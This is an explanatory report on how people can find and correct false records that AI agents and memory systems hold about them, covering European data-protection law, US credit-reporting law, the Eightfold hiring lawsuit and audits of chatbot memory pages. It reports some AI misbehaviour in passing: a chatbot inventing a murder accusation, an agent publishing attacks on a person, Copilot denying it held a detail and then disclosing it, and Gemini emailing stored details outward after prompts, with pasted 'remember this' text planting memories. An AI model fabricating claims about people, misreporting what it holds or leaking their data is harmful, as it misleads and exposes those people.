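It is unclear whether a woman can contest a prediction that uses a bad method but rests on true facts, such as that she is "unreliable" because she has moved three times. The argument that she can seems stronger, given the court's emphasis on purpose. But she would first have to find out what the method was, and Häuselmann warns that companies can use trade secrets to restrict access to data.

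### Statements a model has made up

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it made up a story that he had murdered his children. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on his behalf in March 2025. In April 2024, noyb had filed a complaint in Austria for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date.

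OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. In May 2024 a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took the preliminary view that such warnings are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy principle. The taskforce did not issue a ruling on OpenAI.

Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis and for not informing people adequately. A court annulled the fine in March 2026 on grounds of jurisdiction, so this case also left open whether an invented statement breaches the duty of accuracy.

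When an agent invents something about a person, that person needs to know whom to ask for a correction. The CNIL distinguishes between what a model has memorised from its training data and what it infers from material in the prompt. It considers whoever uses the system, not the model's provider, responsible for personal data inferred from the prompt. So if the landlord's agent reads a web page about Dana and adds a court judgment that never happened, she should write to the landlord.

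If the model itself has memorised something false about her, she may have rights against its provider. The CNIL thinks the GDPR can apply to a model trained on personal data unless the model is anonymous. It recommends that the provider query the model to see what it has memorised about her. If the provider cannot tell, it should inform her that memorisation is possible. If it still has the training data, it should correct them and consider retraining the model unless the burden would be disproportionate. It could retrain once for several requests, but would still have to answer each person within the GDPR's usual time limits.

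In guidance from July 2024, the CNIL judged that providers usually could not identify the parts of a model that relate to one person. False notes in an agent's own memory do not raise this problem because they are stored outside the model.

Li and colleagues think regulators rely too heavily on accuracy. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which users trust a more accurate system more and stop checking its output. They also point out that text can mislead by oversimplifying. A dossier might correctly list Dana's court case and two late payments but leave out nine years of rent paid on time. She could ask the landlord to complete it under Article 16, but the two of them might well disagree about how much of her history it should include.

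### What regulators expect of agents

The ICO presents its chapter on agents as a survey of emerging risks and plans to set out what it expects of organisations in a later code of practice, so the chapter is best read as early opinion. People the ICO consulted were concerned that one false statement in an agent's memory could affect many decisions. The remedy might be as simple as resetting some preferences or as difficult as repairing a model.

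In one of the ICO's examples, which is very close to Dana's case, a lettings company uses an agent to judge whether a potential tenant is reliable, and the agent relies on incorrect information. An existing system might use only sources that the company has approved. The ICO expects that a future agent could choose its own sources from a vast number of data sets and add inferences, which would make the original error and its effects hard to find and amend. Agents that search the open web already come close to this.

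The Spanish guide is firmer. The AEPD issued the current version in February 2026 for organisations, and it does not cover home use. If an agent's memory holds personal data, the organisation must design that memory from the start so that people can exercise all their GDPR rights, including access, rectification and restriction. The same applies to logs of the agent's actions. A company therefore could not excuse itself by saying that entries in its agent's memory can't be edited.

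The guide also suggests that organisations meet this duty by cataloguing the memory, making it searchable, and separating it by purpose, case and user. They can also record where each piece of data came from, when the agent obtained it, and who changed it later. In a footnote on letting users switch memory off, the AEPD adds that telling an agent in a prompt to disregard what it has stored is not the same as switching memory off. By the same logic, a landlord who only told his agent to ignore "evicted in 2023" would not have corrected the record.

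Logs help trace an error, but they also preserve copies of it. The AEPD notes that they can contain data about people who have nothing to do with the task, and that outside services may keep their own logs and memories. It suggests that a component shared between many tasks, such as the language model, should log almost none of the content it handles. The organisation would then keep a separate log for each task, and Dana's error would be stored in fewer places.

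### Recent and proposed changes

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the right to rectification. The revised British text of Article 18, *Right to restriction of processing*, still covers data whose accuracy someone contests. The act did change the right of access. People are now entitled only to what a reasonable and proportionate search finds, and an organisation can pause the deadline for responding while it waits for details it needs from them. The search rule largely wrote existing practice into law, but it may matter more with agents, because the ICO expects their complicated information flows to make it harder to find everything held on one person.

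In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments. It would leave Articles 16, 18 and 19 as they are, but let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. If Dana wanted her dossier both to check it for mistakes and to use it in a dispute with the landlord, the company could cite the dispute as a reason to refuse.

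## Do American laws on consumer reports and personal data cover dossiers made by AI?

The United States has no general law like the GDPR. An American's right to see and correct a dossier depends on who compiled it, what it is used for, and where she lives. The main federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, covers reports on job applicants and tenants as well as credit reports. It probably applies if Dana's landlord buys a dossier from a screening company, but probably not if he has his own agent compile one.

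### What counts as a consumer report?

Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the Fair Credit Reporting Act, described a company with dossiers on 45 million people. The dossiers covered drinking, adultery and "marital discords", and the company had learned much of this from neighbours. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik cite his description in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), their lawsuit against the AI hiring company Eightfold.

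The act defines a consumer report as any communication of information by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The information must also be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other things, such as a rental home. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, usually for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people in order to provide such reports to third parties.

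The definitions are partly circular, since a report has to come from an agency and an agency is someone who provides reports. Companies that want to avoid the act therefore tend to argue both that they aren't agencies and that what they provide aren't reports.

Neither definition mentions technology. "Evicted in 2023" bears on Dana's reputation whether a clerk or an AI agent found it. But if the landlord's own agent searches the web and gives the result only to him, nobody is providing reports to third parties. The act also exempts people who report only their own dealings with someone, so Dana's previous landlord can tell the next one about the court case without becoming a reporting agency.

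### From the report to a correction

If a screening company's agent compiles the dossier and the company sells it to the landlord, the company must follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of its reports. A company with reasonable procedures can still make a mistake without breaking the law. But a company that copied lists of new eviction cases and never checked how they ended would have trouble showing that its procedures were reasonable.

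People have used the same duty to challenge scores. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) describes a coding error that allegedly changed some people's credit scores for about three weeks in 2022. As with Nowak's exam script, the complaint was that the scores were wrong by the agency's own method, so nobody had to show that the method was bad. Because the case settled, it sets no precedent.

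The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects job applicants better than prospective tenants. Before obtaining a report on an applicant, an employer must tell her in a separate document and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a description of her rights, so she has a chance to correct an error before she loses the job. A landlord can reject a prospective tenant without first showing her the report. He must then tell her which company supplied it and that she can get a free copy and dispute it, but someone else may have rented the apartment by the time she reads it.

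Dana can also ask the company for her file without waiting for a refusal. The company has to show her the information in it and, in most cases, the sources. But the act does not require it to disclose risk scores, so she might see "evicted in 2023" but not her score of 72 out of 100.

If she disputes the entry, the company has 30 days to reinvestigate it for free, plus up to 15 more if she sends further information during that period. It must notify whoever supplied the information within five business days, and then delete or correct anything it finds inaccurate or incomplete or cannot verify.

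The rule on unverifiable information could be very useful for correcting what agents record, and the GDPR has no rule this clear. If the agent kept no note of where it found the eviction, the company will have trouble verifying it and should delete it. But if the company only asks the website's operator, who confirms the eviction from the same outdated list, the error may remain.

If the reinvestigation does not settle the dispute, Dana can add a brief statement of her side. The company may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it, and must include the statement or a summary in later reports. Article 16 of the GDPR does not expressly give her this right when her challenge fails. The company must also tell recent recipients about a deletion, but only if she asks.

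A corrected entry can still hurt her. Agencies generally must leave out unfavourable information, other than criminal convictions, after seven years, so "eviction case filed in 2023, dismissed" could stay in her file until 2030.

### How well have disputes worked?

The best evidence is old and comes from credit files. For a study published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce the act, helped 1,001 people check 2,968 of their credit reports. About 26% of the participants found at least one potentially important error. After disputes were filed, 21% of all participants had a report changed and 13% had a different credit score. About 5% had their score change enough that they might have got a cheaper loan.

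Most participants who disputed something got at least part of what they wanted, though they had expert help that few people have. In 2015 the FTC reported on 121 participants whose disputes had left something unresolved. By then, 37 accepted that the original information was right and 84 still thought some of it was wrong, though the FTC did not establish who was right. Half of the 84 planned to give up.

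Figures from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the other federal agency that enforces the act, look much worse. It reported in January 2022 that the three big credit bureaus had provided relief in response to fewer than 2% of the complaints it examined from 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. These figures don't measure how often disputes succeed, because people often complain to the regulator after a dispute has failed, and some of the complaints may come from firms that mass-produce disputes.

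Credit files are also fairly easy to check, because a bank that reports a late payment has an account number and its own records. An agent may build its dossier from websites that have neither, which probably makes errors more common. The lack of records could also make disputes easier to win, if companies actually delete what they cannot verify.

### The case against Eightfold

Kistler and Bhaumik filed their complaint in a California state court on 20 January 2026. Eightfold sells hiring software to more than 100 companies, including Microsoft, PayPal and Morgan Stanley. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. She applied for several jobs at PayPal in December 2025, through web addresses containing "eightfold.ai", and was never invited to an interview. Bhaumik, a project manager, applied to Microsoft for a job in responsible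 AI and received an automated rejection two days later.

According to the complaint, which draws on Eightfold's own publications, the software first uses a language model to compare the applicant's skills and past jobs with the vacancy. It then makes estimates like her likely future job titles, how likely she is to join a company like this one, and how closely she resembles people who have done the job well. It combines these estimates into a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. Eightfold trained the software on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that employers typically review only the highly ranked applicants.

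The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold's information about applicants comes from the applicants themselves, employers, the company's existing data and outside websites. They also say Eightfold's privacy policy lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources and allows the company to infer people's attitudes and intelligence. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert", which an applicant might well want to contest.

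The two women also allege, "upon information and belief", that Eightfold collected their social media profiles, location data and internet activity. The legal phrase means that they believe this but cannot yet prove it. Because they have never seen their files, they cannot point to any false statement in them.

The plaintiffs' federal claims are mainly about missing procedures. They say Eightfold supplied reports without requiring employers to certify that they had told applicants about the reports, had got their permission and would let them dispute errors. If the plaintiffs win, applicants should get notices and copies of their reports, but the court may not have to decide whether an applicant can dispute a Match Score she thinks is too low.

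The act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, and the related California law provides at least $10,000. The plaintiffs want to represent every job applicant in the United States whom Eightfold's tools evaluated within the time limits for suing, so total damages could be very large.

Eightfold denies the allegations. It told reporters that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", the National Law Review reports. In March it moved the case to the federal court for Northern California, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it makes software which employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its July reply brief, it added that it does not compile dossiers from third-party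 sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). On 1 October, Mills (2026) still described the question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

### Is a candidate profile a consumer report?

Kistler and Bhaumik say that the act has no exemption for AI, and Eightfold accepts in its reply that the act applies to reporting agencies "regardless of the technology they use". The two sides disagree about whether Eightfold is a reporting agency.

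The wording of the act favors the plaintiffs. A prediction of how well someone will do in a job surely bears on her personal characteristics, and employers pay for it to help decide whom to interview. An agency need only assemble *or* evaluate information, so a company that scores people might qualify even if someone else collected the facts.

They also rely on 2024 guidance in which the CFPB suggested that a company could be a reporting agency if it used public sources or other employers' data to score workers, or collected data to train the algorithm that scores them. But the CFPB withdrew the guidance in May 2025, so the court owes it little deference, though it might still find the reasoning persuasive.

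Eightfold's best argument is that an employer that sorts its own applications isn't a reporting agency, and buying a program to do the sorting should not turn the program's maker into one. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* compares Eightfold to a company that sells database software, which does not become a reporting agency because its customers store personal data. If the plaintiffs' reading covered every tool that evaluates a CV, it would cover much ordinary office software. Eightfold also says the Match Score measures a candidate's fit for one particular job, and is not a stand-alone score for the person.

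Eightfold has a helpful precedent too. LinkedIn used to offer employers a "Reference Search", which listed people who might have worked with an applicant because they were at the same company at the same time (Mintz, 2015). Several applicants sued under the FCRA. A federal magistrate judge dismissed their claims in *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2015), partly because people had given LinkedIn their work histories to share them. Eightfold could make a similar argument about CVs. However, a Match Score judges the applicant, unlike a list of possible referees.

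The answer should depend on where the information about each applicant comes from. If Eightfold's software only compares an applicant's CV with the job description, the company's comparison of its product to other software is fairly convincing. The billion profiles behind the model are mostly about other people, so they are weak evidence that Eightfold assembled a report on that applicant. But if the software adds information from GitHub, or keeps her application to one employer and uses it when she applies to another, it is doing more than processing applications for one employer. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that it does both, and a court deciding whether to dismiss a case normally has to assume that plausible factual allegations are true. The court may therefore have to wait for evidence from both sides before it can weigh Eightfold's denial.

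Dana's screening company would have a much weaker defence than Eightfold. It searches for her by name, collects statements about her from other people's websites and sells the result to landlords. Proxmire's company did the same with neighbours. Even a complete victory for Eightfold might not help the screening company if the court ruled that way because Eightfold does not collect outside information.

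### California's right to correct

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information about them. The business normally has 45 days to respond and can extend this to 90. The law treats inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone, so a Californian can arguably contest an inference such as "unreliable tenant" as well as a factual claim such as "evicted in 2023".

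One of the regulations seems well suited to records made by AI agents. If the business is not the source of the information and has no documents to support it, the person's word may be enough to establish that it is wrong. A tenant who has never been to court might then get an entry about a court case corrected without sending any documents.

However, the right applies only to businesses that are big or that deal in personal data on a large scale, which leaves out most small landlords. It also excludes information lawfully available from government records, so a landlord could argue that the law doesn't cover a court case, though the register would not have recorded that Dana was evicted. The California act also largely does not apply to reports that the FCRA already regulates.

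New California rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The California rules cover important decisions, including those about jobs and housing, when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business must warn people beforehand, explain on request how it used the technology, and let them opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a human instead.

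These rules would not apply if the landlord's staff considered the dossier and made their own decision. That limit makes sense if the concern is machines making decisions, but it means the rules would not help Dana if the staff carefully considered a dossier that listed an eviction that never happened.

### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

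The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers leases on homes as well as jobs, loans and insurance. It applies when an automated system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, even if a person makes the decision. That threshold is much lower than California's. The landlord must tell Dana that he uses such a system. If he refuses her, he has 30 days to describe the system's part in the decision and explain how she can find out more, including where it got her data. She can then ask him to correct personal data that are factually wrong or materially inaccurate.

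She can also ask for a human to reconsider the refusal, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision, must consider relevant primary evidence that is available, such as a court order Dana sends, and must not simply defer to the system. This is better than the appeal in which a conscientious employee confirms a refusal because the file lists a 2023 eviction.

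Colorado law resolves the dispute over opinions in favour of record keepers, who do not have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Dana can have the eviction removed, but the law does not expressly require the landlord to recalculate a score of 72 that depended on it. She would have to ask for the whole decision to be reconsidered.

The law also has an odd exception for systems that only summarise or present information for a human, as long as they produce no score, recommendation, prediction "or other inference" that materially influences the decision. An agent that rates Dana 72 out of 100 is covered, but one that copies "evicted in 2023" from a website and leaves the landlord to draw his own conclusion may not be, although he is just as likely to refuse her. If the agent had guessed the eviction from a change of address, Dana could argue that this was an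 inference. That argument would be harder to make if the agent had merely left out the word "dismissed".

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights, so Dana cannot sue under the new law. In most cases, the landlord gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That seems very little for a law that covers most important decisions about the state's residents.

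The attorney general published draft rules in October 2026 and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months before the rules apply. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups want stronger rules.

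### Which agents fall outside these laws?

The biggest gap in the FCRA's coverage is dossiers that landlords and employers make with their own AI agents. In 1970 it was expensive to investigate a stranger, so most businesses bought reports from specialised companies, and Congress regulated those companies. A landlord can now have an agent search for every applicant at little cost. As more landlords do this, the FCRA will cover fewer dossiers. It might still cover one of the agent's sources, for example if the agent buys a list of evictions from a data company that sells it for screening tenants.

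Colorado's law exempts general-purpose chatbots if nobody intends or configures them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. A landlord who sets up a chatbot to vet tenants presumably intends it for such decisions, but a landlord who pastes in an application and asks "anything I should worry about?" might claim the exemption.

The FCRA mostly does not cover personal assistants either. Dana's assistant works for her, and its maker does not sell reports about her to landlords. If the assistant gets her history wrong on an application form, she has to rely on state privacy law or the product's settings. The FCRA also offers little help to bystanders mentioned in the records of someone else's assistant.

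The act would not have helped Scott Shambaugh either. The agent that attacked him published its claims publicly, and nobody was deciding whether to give him a loan, a job or a home. A person in his position would probably have to sue for defamation, which is slow and expensive, and would first have to find out who was running the agent.

Dana's rights therefore depend largely on how the landlord got the dossier, which she had no part in deciding. If he bought it, she can see the entry, dispute it and expect an answer within about a month. If his own agent wrote the same words and her state has no privacy law that covers him, he may not even have to tell her that the dossier exists.

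## How can users see what an agent holds about them?

Dana can inspect her own assistant more easily than the landlord's agent, because she can open its settings. Depending on the product, she may find a list of separate memories, a summary or a set of short files there. She can also ask the assistant what it remembers, check which memories it used for a particular answer, or make a formal request for her data. None of these methods is certain to show her everything the assistant holds about her.

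### Lists, files and summaries

Claude has the simplest arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as it stood in late November 2026, the settings list everything Claude remembers by topic. Users can read, edit or delete each one, or tell Claude in a chat to change or forget something. By default, Claude does not store sensitive topics such as health or religion. If users allow them, a notice appears each time Claude saves one. Claude never stores criminal history or immigration status, even on request. This ban would probably not stop it from recording "evicted in 2023", because an eviction case is a civil matter.

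Each topic is stored in a short file. Anthropic's 2026 announcement *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* promises that if a user corrects her company's old name in one file, the name will be right in every later conversation. That presumably depends on the old name being in only one file. If the eviction appears under both housing and money, Dana has to find it in both files.

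ChatGPT has two versions of memory. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, updated in late October 2026, explains that the older version keeps a list of saved memories, which users can edit or delete one at a time. The newer version keeps updating a summary, and users can highlight a passage in it and write a correction. OpenAI admits that the summary is incomplete and may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. OpenAI does not define "unsuitable", and users might particularly want to check details left out for that reason.

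A summary is quicker to read than a long list, but it makes individual records harder to contest. If Dana reads that she "has had difficulties with landlords", she cannot tell whether that comes from the false eviction record or from her complaints about a broken boiler.

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a list of things users have asked Gemini to save, each of which they can edit or delete. This help page is undated and may be out of date. The list does not cover what Gemini picks up from earlier conversations. Google extended this use of past chats from subscribers to free users in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). By 26 October 2026, Gemini also had a "Memory summary" setting, which Google (2026) mentions on its privacy page. The same page covers how to ask Google to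 correct inaccurate data in Gemini's responses.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audits what commercial agents remember. It leaves out Meta's assistant, which had long-term memory in early 2026, because Meta dropped the feature during the audit.

### Asking the agent, checking its sources, and requesting the data

OpenAI also suggests asking ChatGPT what it remembers. The model generates the answer like any other, using the notes the software has put into its context, so the answer can miss a note that the software's search did not retrieve.

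Some products show which memories went into an answer. Below a response, ChatGPT may list "Sources" such as a past chat, a saved memory, a file or a connected email. The user can open them and correct or delete some of them on the spot. Showing sources seems the most promising way to catch an error in time. If Dana's assistant drafted "yes" to a question about past evictions, a link to the memory behind that answer would lead her to the mistake before the landlord saw the form. But the link would come too late if the assistant submitted the form while she was asleep.

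These labels can also be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response, and Google warns that Gemini may display its "Your saved info" label by mistake. Google says only that Gemini "will try to" explain what information it used from connected apps, and suggests that users ask if it doesn't.

A formal request, such as one under the GDPR, can reveal more. ChatGPT users obtained their files this way for a study by Dash and colleagues, who could then trace each memory to the message behind it. A list of memories does not allow this. Claude users can get their memory entries by exporting their data, without making a legal request.

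A request can take a month, though, and few people will want to read through years of conversations. The results may also miss some inferences. When ChatGPT draws on past chats, it works out what is relevant as it responds, so it could conclude that Dana is a risky tenant without storing that conclusion.

### How much do the memory pages leave out?

Jarin and colleagues tested this in June and July 2026. They opened free accounts with five services and invented two people, each with 83 personal details such as a blood type, a bankruptcy or a favourite food. They chose unusual details so that a model could not easily guess them. In the first round they worked the details into ordinary conversations, such as requests for help with an email, and never asked the agent to remember anything.

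They then deleted the conversations but left the memory in place. To look for the details, they read the memory page where there was one, asked a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and finally asked about each detail separately. The table shows the share of the 83 details that each method found.

| Agent | Memory page | General question | Question about each detail |
|---|---|---|---|
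| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |

The paper's summary says the memory pages revealed around 20% less than the agents stored, meaning percentage points. On average the pages showed 21% of the details while separate questions found 42%, so the pages showed only about half as many. Claude's page did as well as the separate questions, but they did not find all the same details, since the three methods together found 31%.

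Asking about each detail is hardly practical for users, because they would have to know what to ask. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for errors. Dana, who was never evicted, would not think to ask "Do you remember my eviction?" The researchers looked only for details they had supplied, so the audit does not show how many false records a memory page might leave out.

A single "no" from an agent is also weak evidence that it lacks the information. Copilot denied having a user's date of birth when researchers asked for it directly, then disclosed it in response to a different prompt. ChatGPT disclosed 71% of the details at least once, but only 35% of its answers to the separate questions contained the correct detail.

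In a second round, the researchers pasted in text containing phrases like "remember this" and then asked for something routine, such as a summary. With all three methods counted, Copilot held 65% of the details, up from 40%, and Claude held 47%, up from 31%. Copilot's memory page showed 40% of the details, up from none. So the wording of a letter or email can add a record to the assistant's memory of a user who only wanted help with a reply.

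The audit covered only two invented people, and paid accounts may behave differently. By August 2026 Anthropic had moved users to a new version of memory, so the audit may describe the old one. Some of the "hidden" details may also have come from deleted conversations that a company had not finished removing, rather than from a hidden memory. This makes little difference to the user at the time, since either way the agent has information that she cannot see on the page.

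### What deletion leaves behind

ChatGPT stores a saved memory separately from the chat it came from, so deleting one leaves the other. To remove "evicted in 2023" completely, Dana would have to delete the memory and the chat, correct the summary, and check her files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. As of October 2026, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

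Deleting a chat can also destroy evidence. OpenAI warns that not even its support staff can recover a deleted chat. If Dana told ChatGPT that the court had dismissed her case, that chat is her evidence that the software dropped the word "dismissed", so she should export it before deleting it.

Claude's memories also remain after a user deletes the chats they came from. In the older version of its memory, deleting a conversation removed it from the memory too.

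People who use Claude at work have less control. In August 2026, if an employer turned memory off for the whole organisation, Anthropic immediately deleted everyone's entries. By late November, Anthropic instead kept the entries in case the employer turned memory back on, but employees could not view or delete them in their settings while memory was off. The new rule prevents an administrator's decision from erasing people's useful memories, but an employee with a false record now can't correct it until her employer turns memory back on.

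Google keeps some Gemini conversations for human reviewers. In March 2025, it stated that deleting activity did not delete chats that reviewers had seen, which it kept for up to three years, separately from the user's account (Google, 2025). Terms.Law, a legal website, reports that the rule was still in place in 2026. These copies are no longer connected to the user, so they should not affect what Gemini tells her, but she cannot delete them.

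Jarin and colleagues also tested deletion by erasing all chats and memories, waiting 48 hours, and asking about the details again. In the tests with ordinary conversations, the share of Claude's answers that disclosed the right detail fell from 10% to under 1%, while ChatGPT's fell only from 35% to 27%. Google's instructions described an option to delete all of Gemini's memories, but it was missing, so the researchers deleted the activity history instead.

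They conclude that users cannot rely on deletion. That may be too harsh, because OpenAI warns that deletions take time to have full effect, and two days may not be enough. Copilot's results also don't fit a delete button that simply fails. After deletion, they fell from 33% to 2% for the pasted texts but hardly changed for the ordinary conversations (25% before, 24% after). Repeating the test after five or six weeks would show how much of the problem is delay.

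Deleting a record does not delete copies stored elsewhere either. Google and Anthropic both let people import memories from other assistants, and Google's *Make the switch* also describes importing whole chat histories. Someone who switches assistants may therefore bring an old error with them. Agents can also send records to other people. When the researchers gave Gemini access to email and used prompts designed to draw out memories, it sent 59 of the 83 details to an outside address at least once. The memory page covers only what the agent holds, so a user would have to look through her sent mail to find these disclosures.

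### Whose account does the agent keep?

Even a complete list might not tell Dana whether an entry repeats something she said or something the agent concluded. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined this by reading the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects. Four were companions built to act as a friend or partner, four were assistants, one was a system meant for both purposes, and three were components. The researchers also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Nine of the women described their companions as romantic partners.

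The assistant GAIA accepts only the user's own statements as evidence about them, so it does not record its guesses as facts. The companion Miru also stores the model's own impressions of the user. This division between assistants and companions is not strict, and the companion N.E.K.O records the user's corrections. But users cannot tell from a conversation whether a system stores its own impressions of them.

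Some records also change without the user seeing it. The assistant Sentient merges duplicates and resolves contradictions while the user is away. Miru records how the user reacted to its earlier messages, and Feng and colleagues found no code that would show the user that record.

Programs differ just as much in what they do when they "forget" a record. GAIA keeps outdated facts alongside the current ones, while the assistant Leon marks a record as deleted and erases it later. In Ombre Brain, a memory component, memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. A false record about something distressing could therefore outlast a true one about something dull. The researchers did not run any of these programs, so they can describe what the code is meant to do but not how often it works as intended.

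Some of the women preferred not to look at what their companions wrote. One set up email for her companion so that it could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Another rarely interfered with her companion's diary, but made it delete a public post that revealed her occupation. Feng and colleagues propose "protective visibility", which means that users need not review everything an agent writes about itself, but should always be able to inspect and correct records about themselves, and actions that affect other people. This is a sensible principle, but some records are about both the agent and the user. For example, a diary entry about the agent's afternoon may well include a guess about the user's mood.

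In an earlier study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their early twenties, about ChatGPT's memory. These participants also wanted the agent to tell them what it had inferred and let them delete it, and one wanted to know how confident it was in its inferences. Another complained that ChatGPT announced when it updated a memory but not which memory it was using. Sources now partly addresses this. One doubted that deleting a memory removed it from the company's database.

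Several participants thought that ChatGPT remembered things only within a single conversation. People who believe this have no reason to look for a memory page.

### Earlier systems that people could argue with

Since the 1990s, Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, has argued that users should be able to see what information a program holds about them and why, and to change it. She calls a user model, a program's stored representation of its user, "scrutable" if it allows this.

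Researchers in education built many such systems, called open learner models, which show a student the program's estimate of what she knows. In 1995 Susan Bull and Helen Pain described Mr Collins, a language tutor that recorded the student's own opinion of her knowledge alongside the program's. If the two differed, she could argue for her view, and a short test could settle the disagreement. This is a good precedent for contesting an inference, but few disputes about people are so easy to test, and a quiz can't establish whether Dana is a reliable tenant.

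Trials of open learner models have often measured how much people learned rather than whether the models became more accurate. For example, Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven reported two classroom experiments in 2017 with 302 pupils in total who were learning to solve equations. In the first, pupils who could see the program's estimates of their skills learned more. In the second, which was larger, seeing the estimates helped only when pupils also had a say in which problems to do next. Perhaps people benefit more from seeing a record when they can act on it, but two experiments in maths lessons are weak evidence for a claim about AI agents.

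### Should the law require a memory page?

Many countries already regulate some parts of user interfaces, for example by requiring marketing emails to have an unsubscribe button. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue for regulating agents' interfaces in a similar way. They examined 22 agents and identified six features that regulators could require, including a memory that users can inspect and edit. Regulators should stop companies from burying this feature deep in a settings menu, and independent evaluators could check that it works.

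They also recommend starting with features that companies have the least reason to offer voluntarily. By that standard, a rule about what a memory page must contain would do more good than a rule that the page must exist. ChatGPT and Claude already have memory pages, but companies have much less reason to make them complete than to provide them, because users can easily see that a page is missing but can hardly ever see that it is incomplete.

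Jarin and colleagues recommend that providers disclose all information about a user that can influence what the agent does later. This would be fairly easy for an agent that works from a list of notes. If the agent can search every past conversation, though, the disclosure would have to include the entire chat history, and a user would need a good search tool to find anything in it.

It may well be that few people will look at what an agent holds about them, but there is little evidence on this. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study had turned memory on but "never opened the management interface", and some others did not know it existed. Feng, Xiao and Shen cite research which found that people made limited use of the page where they could review their smart speaker recordings. Neither finding shows how many people check what an AI agent remembers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could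 presumably count how many users open their memory pages, and publishing the figures would largely settle the question.

A memory page that people rarely open can still be useful once something has gone wrong. Many people look at their credit file only after a bank has refused them, and Dana might open her assistant's memory only after noticing a wrong answer on a form. Low use is a stronger objection to relying on memory pages alone, because someone who never notices the effects of an error will not look for it.

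The alternative is to show people records before they ask. Zhang and colleagues suggest that new memories could stay "pending" until the user approves them, though they recognise that too many choices wear people out. The burden might be bearable, since the 65 people whose ChatGPT memories Dash and colleagues studied would each have had about 32 to approve over at least three months. Newer systems that continually rewrite a summary would have to request approval more often or group their changes. Claude's notices about sensitive topics are a compromise, since they interrupt users only for the records most likely to matter to them. But an eviction may not count as sensitive, and then Dana would never get a notice about it.

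## How should an agent's memory store a correction?

Suppose Dana finds "evicted in 2023" in her assistant's memory and tells the assistant that the court dismissed the case. The memory software can store her statement alongside the old record, overwrite the old record, keep it but stop using it, mark it as disputed, or delete it. This choice affects what the assistant puts on her next application form and whether anyone can later work out what went wrong.

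### Adding the correction next to the error

Mem0 used to update or delete old memories when new information contradicted them, but the version it released in April 2026 only adds new ones. Mem0 says that if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the software keeps both facts and relies on its search to rank the current one higher. The company reports that its score on LoCoMo, a test of recall from long conversations, rose from 71.4 to 91.6, although it redesigned its search at the same time.

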